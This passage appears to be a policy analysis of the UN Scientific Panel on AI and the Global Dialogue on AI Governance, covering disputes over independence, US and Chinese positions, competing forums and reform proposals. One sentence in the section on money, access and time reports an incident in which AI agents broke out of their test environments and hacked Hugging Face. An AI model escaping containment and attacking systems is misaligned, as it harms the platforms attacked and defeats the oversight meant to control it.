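Line-by-line approval is slow and lets governments weaken sentences they dislike. But a government that has approved a sentence about the evidence will find it awkward to dispute that sentence when treaty talks begin. The Panel gives up this benefit. No government has accepted anything in its report, so a delegation can ignore a finding in New York without contradicting itself.

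Copying the IPCC would probably make things worse, though. Oweke notes that its approval sessions have become harder as climate politics has become more divided, and AI moves too fast for a report every six years. The United States voted against appointing the Panel's members, so agreeing on a text with it every year would be very difficult. A more modest change would let governments submit questions to the Panel while the members keep control of the answers. That would give governments a reason to read the report, and the Assembly could add this to the terms of reference in the 2027 review.

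During the negotiations, according to Oweke, developing countries wanted a limited channel for guiding the Panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel that might let governments influence the Panel. Both sides wanted to protect it from large technology companies.

### The dispute over independence

Two days after the presentation, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown how it secures its independence from industry and states. All five work at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. They object that outsiders cannot check the Panel's independence, but they do not allege that anyone has captured it or doubt its members' integrity.

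Tucker and colleagues are most convincing on money and interests. The panel's report names the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Resolution 79/325 requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. This matters because four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology companies, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. The European Medicines Agency publishes declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues prefer the public database, which seems right for a panel that warns about the power of a few companies.

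Their doubts about interference by states are less persuasive. They call it unclear whether governments filter the Panel's reports, but the resolution contains no approval step, and the Panel stated in the report that it had full discretion over the content. The secretariat is a more realistic concern because it sits within ODET, which has its own policy mandate. According to Oweke, member states had not wanted ODET to have that role and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. ODET is also taking over coordination of the Dialogue's secretariat for New York. One office will then support both the scientists and the political meeting they report to, which should help coordination but make it harder to keep the two separate.

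Tucker and colleagues also object to the way the Panel handled evidence:

- It criticised safety tests run by developers, yet relied on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them.
- It gave prominence to the most advanced systems and to catastrophic risk without explaining how it had ranked its topics.
- It presented a broad consensus, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement.

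The first problem is partly unavoidable, because the Panel can only assess existing research and companies hold much of the data. It could still explain how far it discounts evidence from companies. On the choice of topics, Bengio had told the Assembly in June that the members chose the working groups together, based on what mattered most for policy. That explains the seven headings, but not why some subjects under them get more emphasis than others.

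Ressa had defended the consensus in advance, at the June meeting and again in Geneva. The report, Ressa said, was the floor of the members' concern and not the ceiling, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence. But requiring more evidence for contested findings can remove reassuring claims as easily as alarming ones. Readers cannot tell which kind the members dropped unless the Panel publishes its disagreements, as Tucker and colleagues propose.

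The statements closest to a reply on independence also came before the criticism. According to the UN transcript, Ressa told the Assembly on 19 June that the members had felt the pull of governments and of an industry-funded field, but had "held the line". Bengio said the Panel was independent of companies, governments and the UN, then asked governments to keep funding its in-person meetings. These assurances were sincere, but they don't answer a request for published declarations and amounts.

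### Thematic briefs and the preparation of New York

The benchmark data in the preliminary report end in spring 2026, so they will be about a year old when the second Dialogue opens. The Panel plans to fill such gaps with thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues, and it had started publishing them by mid-November, according to de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation. De Mooij proposes that Williams and Cha use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the New York session.

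The main reason for this is timing. If the 2027 annual report comes out a few days before the session, as the preliminary one did, governments will have finished most of their work on the common understandings. Briefs can reach them while they are still drafting. The Panel's co-chairs could also present the briefs to the Assembly in early 2027, since the resolution allows two exchanges a year. A brief on how to test advanced systems independently would be a sensible first one, because Guterres and Spain have both asked for common approaches and the Panel has already described what is wrong with current testing.

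Briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke points out, and a delegation that dislikes a finding could use this to dismiss it. Another risk is that the Co-Chairs, who have to find priority areas, ask the Panel to rank the resolution's seven topics, which is the kind of policy choice its mandate excludes. Williams and Cha could avoid this by choosing the topics with governments and asking the Panel only for the evidence on each, although the Panel would be free to decline.

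## Doubts about whether the Dialogue can change anything, and the replies

### No power to bind anyone

The London think tank Chatham House judged the Dialogue and the Panel "mostly powerless" in *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), three weeks after the General Assembly created them, partly because nobody can enforce what they produce. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate the Co-Chairs' summary, "which reduces its political weight".

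Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, a research group, argue on the Global Network Initiative's blog that the world already had enough places to talk but too little action. They say researchers and campaigners had documented most of the harms discussed in Geneva long before the meeting.

The critics are right that the Dialogue's mandate gives it no power to bind anyone. Defenders mostly reply that it can still be useful by connecting existing rules. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the "Dialogue of Dialogues", the idea behind the Geneva plenary of that name, could not constrain the United States or China but could supply "translation keys" between other countries' rules. A developer in a poorer country could then show that a product complies with several sets of rules without paying for a separate certificate for each.

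Speakers in the safety discussion had already tried this kind of work, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, described a comparison between the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers and a framework from ASEAN, the bloc of Southeast Asian countries. It showed some gaps and many more similarities. Syed Ahmed of the IT company Infosys was less encouraging, saying his company had tried to get an AI model to match up different standards and found that the same word can refer to different requirements. For example, "transparency" in one international standard means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a company must keep logs and other evidence.

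Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposed "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 session: shared terminology, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and testing in many languages. Ahmed's experience suggests that shared terminology would achieve little by itself. Specialists would have to match the detailed requirements one by one, and delegates at a two-day meeting could request that work but not complete it. Japan and its partners also managed this work without the Dialogue. The UN would be most useful to countries that have nobody to do the matching.

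The other reply is that the Dialogue gives developing countries an early say in AI governance. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for the Group of 77 and China, compares AI with tax and debt. Many developing countries feel that others wrote the international rules on both, and that those rules are now very hard to correct, so they want to be present earlier for AI. They have won little so far compared with tax, where the UN talks are meant to produce a treaty rather than a discussion. Oweke notes, however, that the Assembly could use its review of the Global Digital Compact to give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome or to start work on a legal instrument.

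### The United States and China

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The US government stayed away from the Dialogue's launch the next day. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated the rejection and named the Dialogue among the forums that "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

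The administration has two main reasons, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It believes international bodies favour burdensome rules and are open to Chinese influence. It also has an alternative, which is to export American chips, models and software so that American standards spread with them.

China takes the opposite position. Its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the same Security Council meeting that governments should develop norms by international consensus, and condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", a reference to US export controls. A year later China was still open to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). CSIS sees self-interest in China's position, since rules made by consensus would dilute American influence. China also risks little by supporting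 the Dialogue, because the Dialogue cannot bind China either.

CSIS judged that the American position "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", because meaningful global governance is difficult without the country that leads the technology. That seems right for any agreement on the most advanced systems, given how much of the computing power for AI is in the United States. The American position matters less for training officials or aligning other countries' rules.

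Accounts disagree about whether the United States attended the Geneva meeting. Aneja and Gupta write of its "absence", then more cautiously of its decision to remain outside or peripheral to the Dialogue. But Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Richardson, in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, also describes a speech by Strickland for the United States, which asked governments to treat industry as a full partner. These two accounts are good evidence that the United States took part, so "absence" is wrong. "Peripheral" is fair, because the United States sent an adviser to a meeting that more than 60 ministers attended.

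Kratsios's remarks in September 2026 fit this limited participation. He told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was objecting to where talks might lead, which leaves room for the talks themselves. His objection also suggests that the United States will resist ambitious common understandings in New York.

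American reluctance predates the Trump administration. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) revealed that in April 2024 the Biden administration sent other governments a confidential paper calling any proposals for new UN panels, funds or mechanisms on AI "premature". The administration argued that the UN should strengthen its existing agencies, and doubted that a scientific panel could reach consensus on technical questions.

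A month before that paper, however, the Biden administration had led the General Assembly to adopt a resolution on trustworthy AI with more than 120 co-sponsors. That administration doubted the need for new UN bodies but accepted that international institutions had a role, while Kratsios rejects global governance as such. A future administration might therefore join in more fully without championing the Dialogue.

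Even the present US administration cooperates on some risks. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The Center on International Cooperation calls the result a narrow deal, but that may be premature. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans for an incident line, and that the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping then ended without a formal AI agreement. If the line opens, the two leading AI powers will have less need of the UN for urgent warnings, but other countries would still need another way to get them.

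### Agreement among 193 countries

At a summit in Geneva in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, how the UN could give developing countries more than a performative role. Baerbock began by conceding that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states." Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, calls this one of the most honest admissions of the event.

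The record so far supports the worry that universal membership limits agreement to what everyone can accept. Negotiators dropped the promised declaration from resolution 79/325, and the four areas of convergence from Geneva are very general. Some participants in a July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also found the Geneva talks abstract.

UN officials tend to answer by citing the UN's legitimacy. Guy Ryder, Under-Secretary-General for Policy, called the "legitimacy of its universality" the organisation's unparalleled advantage, according to the UN transcript of the closing plenary. That legitimacy explains why governments might respect an agreement reached at the UN, but not how they would reach a specific one.

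A better answer is to let smaller groups set standards first. Chatham House suggested in 2026 that interested governments, companies and researchers agree on standards for problems such as deepfake detection, and that other countries could adopt these standards later. Child safety is a promising candidate, since the G7 leaders had already called in June for AI systems suited to a user's age and for joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The Dialogue could give countries outside the G7 a chance to change those commitments before adopting them.

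The alternative is a narrow promise that every country can support. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed this to the Security Council in September 2026. His example was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. If a government raised that ban at the Dialogue, the exclusion of military AI might apply to it.

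Both replies concede part of the objection. If small groups write the standards, the universal Dialogue mostly gives them an audience, and its value depends on whether participants who join later can still change anything.

### The companies that build advanced AI

Gabriel Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, argues in PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* that the UN deals with AI only once it reaches society. He says it has no meaningful presence where companies build, test and release the most advanced systems. No international body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Aneja and Gupta similarly complain that speakers in Geneva discussed harms but seldom said which companies or governments were responsible.

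The agenda partly addresses developers by including transparency and accountability, and Guterres made demands of companies in his opening speech. Rebecca Finlay, the safety discussion's other co-chair, called for companies to disclose more and for independent evaluators to check what they disclose. But none of this gives anyone at the UN access to an unreleased model, so Accascina's main point still holds.

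Accascina proposes a small evaluation unit, which the UN could assemble from existing bodies such as its International Computing Centre. British and American government institutes test advanced models under voluntary agreements with the major companies. He asks why the other 191 countries should not have the same assurance, and suggests that the companies extend those agreements to the UN. He cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since it began work in 1957 although the idea had looked politically impossible four years earlier.

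The precedent shows that rival powers can change their minds, but nuclear inspectors have a standing presence in countries that have accepted it by treaty. A UN unit for AI would depend on the goodwill of companies and on the US government not objecting. In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that officials choose those models through a classified process. A government that treats early access as a security matter is unlikely to want to share it with a UN body.

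The companies may be more willing. At the Security Council, Amodei asked for evaluation systems that let states assess the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks. Such statements are easy to make before anyone asks for access, and a formal request from the UN would show how seriously to take them.

The Dialogue could also work on testing methods without entering a laboratory. Before the Geneva meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap for AI governance with an annex on testing advanced models, which the Panel would help develop. The Panel's task is limited to assessing existing research, but it could say which methods the evidence supports.

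### Competing forums

Governments and the companies they want to influence have many other places to discuss AI. The comparison below draws on Tanner and colleagues and on Oweke.

| Forum | Who takes part | Work on AI |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | A small group of rich countries, with invited partners | A voluntary code for developers; a 2026 declaration on child safety |
| OECD | Mostly rich countries | AI principles; a common way to classify AI incidents |
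| AI summits | Governments, companies and researchers | A declaration on the risks of advanced AI (2023); a network of safety institutes (2024) |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement in July 2026 | A Chinese initiative for cooperation and access to AI |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Secure supply chains for chips and AI |

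In November 2026 the British government proposed the "Manchester Compact", an agreement on human control of AI that it plans to pursue through its 2027 G20 presidency, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

The Dialogue also competes with other forums inside the UN. In September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council has only 15 members, but Altman, Amodei and Bengio all briefed it. Just before the Geneva session, ITU had helped launch an AI for Good Global Commission with about 44 members, including heads of state and the chief executives of Nvidia and Amazon. Executives who can speak to presidents in a group of that size have less reason to wait for a turn to speak at the Dialogue.

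Ryder replies that the Dialogue can be a reference point where governments take stock of what the other forums are doing. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor. But the resolution gives the Dialogue no authority over other forums, so coordination will work only where those forums agree to it.

Governments do not seem to regard the forums as alternatives. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, where El Salvador's ambassador was a Co-Chair and Costa Rica's minister led the safety discussion. The rival forums also have weaknesses. Participants in the July discussion described China's new organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. They also questioned what Pax Silica offers its members.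 Oweke calls the effects of the AI summits uneven and unclear at best. The other forums therefore also struggle to turn statements into results, though they can choose members who already agree.

### Money, access and time

The Dialogue runs on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Chatham House warned in 2025 that UN ODET would apparently depend on direct donations for its work on the new bodies, including from technology companies. This made some experts fear for its independence.

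Money also affects who can attend. According to Richardson, African representatives in Geneva complained that frequent visa refusals keep their experts out of international meetings, and some proposed "AI passports". Five civil society coalitions wrote in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that participants had few chances to engage directly with governments.

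The same critics acknowledge that the Dialogue is unusually open. Aneja and Gupta praise the months of consultations in which the organisers asked how the Dialogue should work and which existing initiatives it should build on. The wide attendance in Geneva is an achievement, but each additional speaker leaves less of the already short time for discussion.

The yearly schedule is harder to defend. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the incident in a thematic brief about two months later, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027, ten months after the attack. The consultations before New York could fill some of the gap, but only if Williams and Cha use them to discuss new evidence as well as the wording of an agreement.

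The Dialogue also faces a change of UN Secretary-General. Guterres, one of its main supporters, is stepping down after ten years, at a time that *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls critical for AI governance. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it. But Chatham House warned in 2026 that it could become a lower priority, which would hurt it because it relies on staff and money from elsewhere in the UN.

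### What critics and supporters want changed before New York

Bogantes Zamora and Finlay set out their proposals in *Fortune* in September 2026. They want common rules under which companies release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols and report incidents. They do not expect the UN to achieve all this by May, so they list steps it could take immediately:

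- **A formal channel for science.** The Panel's evidence should feed into the preparations for New York, because scientists and diplomats currently work on separate tracks.
- **A common baseline for safety.** The UN should build it from existing texts, including the OECD's principles, the G7 code, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.
- **A trust fund for participation.** It would help governments, researchers and civil society groups with little money to attend, as a similar fund does for the IPCC.
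- **Joint regulatory trials.** A few countries would test AI products together under the supervision of their regulators and share the results.

The channel for science is the easiest to set up, since Williams and Cha could invite the Panel's members to the consultations without a new mandate. The trust fund needs donors. Using the OECD principles and the G7 code as a baseline would save time, but smaller groups of mostly rich countries wrote them. Developing countries supported the Dialogue partly to avoid adopting rules that others had written, so they would need a real chance to amend the text.

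The civil society coalitions mostly ask for substantive changes. They want bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, binding accountability standards at every stage of producing and using it, mandatory assessments of its effects on human rights and the environment, and a precautionary approach to new systems. Their procedural requests are more modest, and governments would not have to negotiate any of them. The coalitions want help with visas, confirmed places on the speakers' list and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also want the new Co-Chairs to consult people at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting that falls about halfway between the two sessions.

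Aneja and Gupta likewise want binding rules, with mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for companies and governments. They also want regional meetings with the power to shape the agenda over time. The Dialogue cannot impose binding rules under its present terms, but Aneja and Gupta also suggest that it help regulators with tools such as procurement standards. A government that buys AI systems can require information from the seller under its own law, without waiting for the other 192 UN member states to agree.
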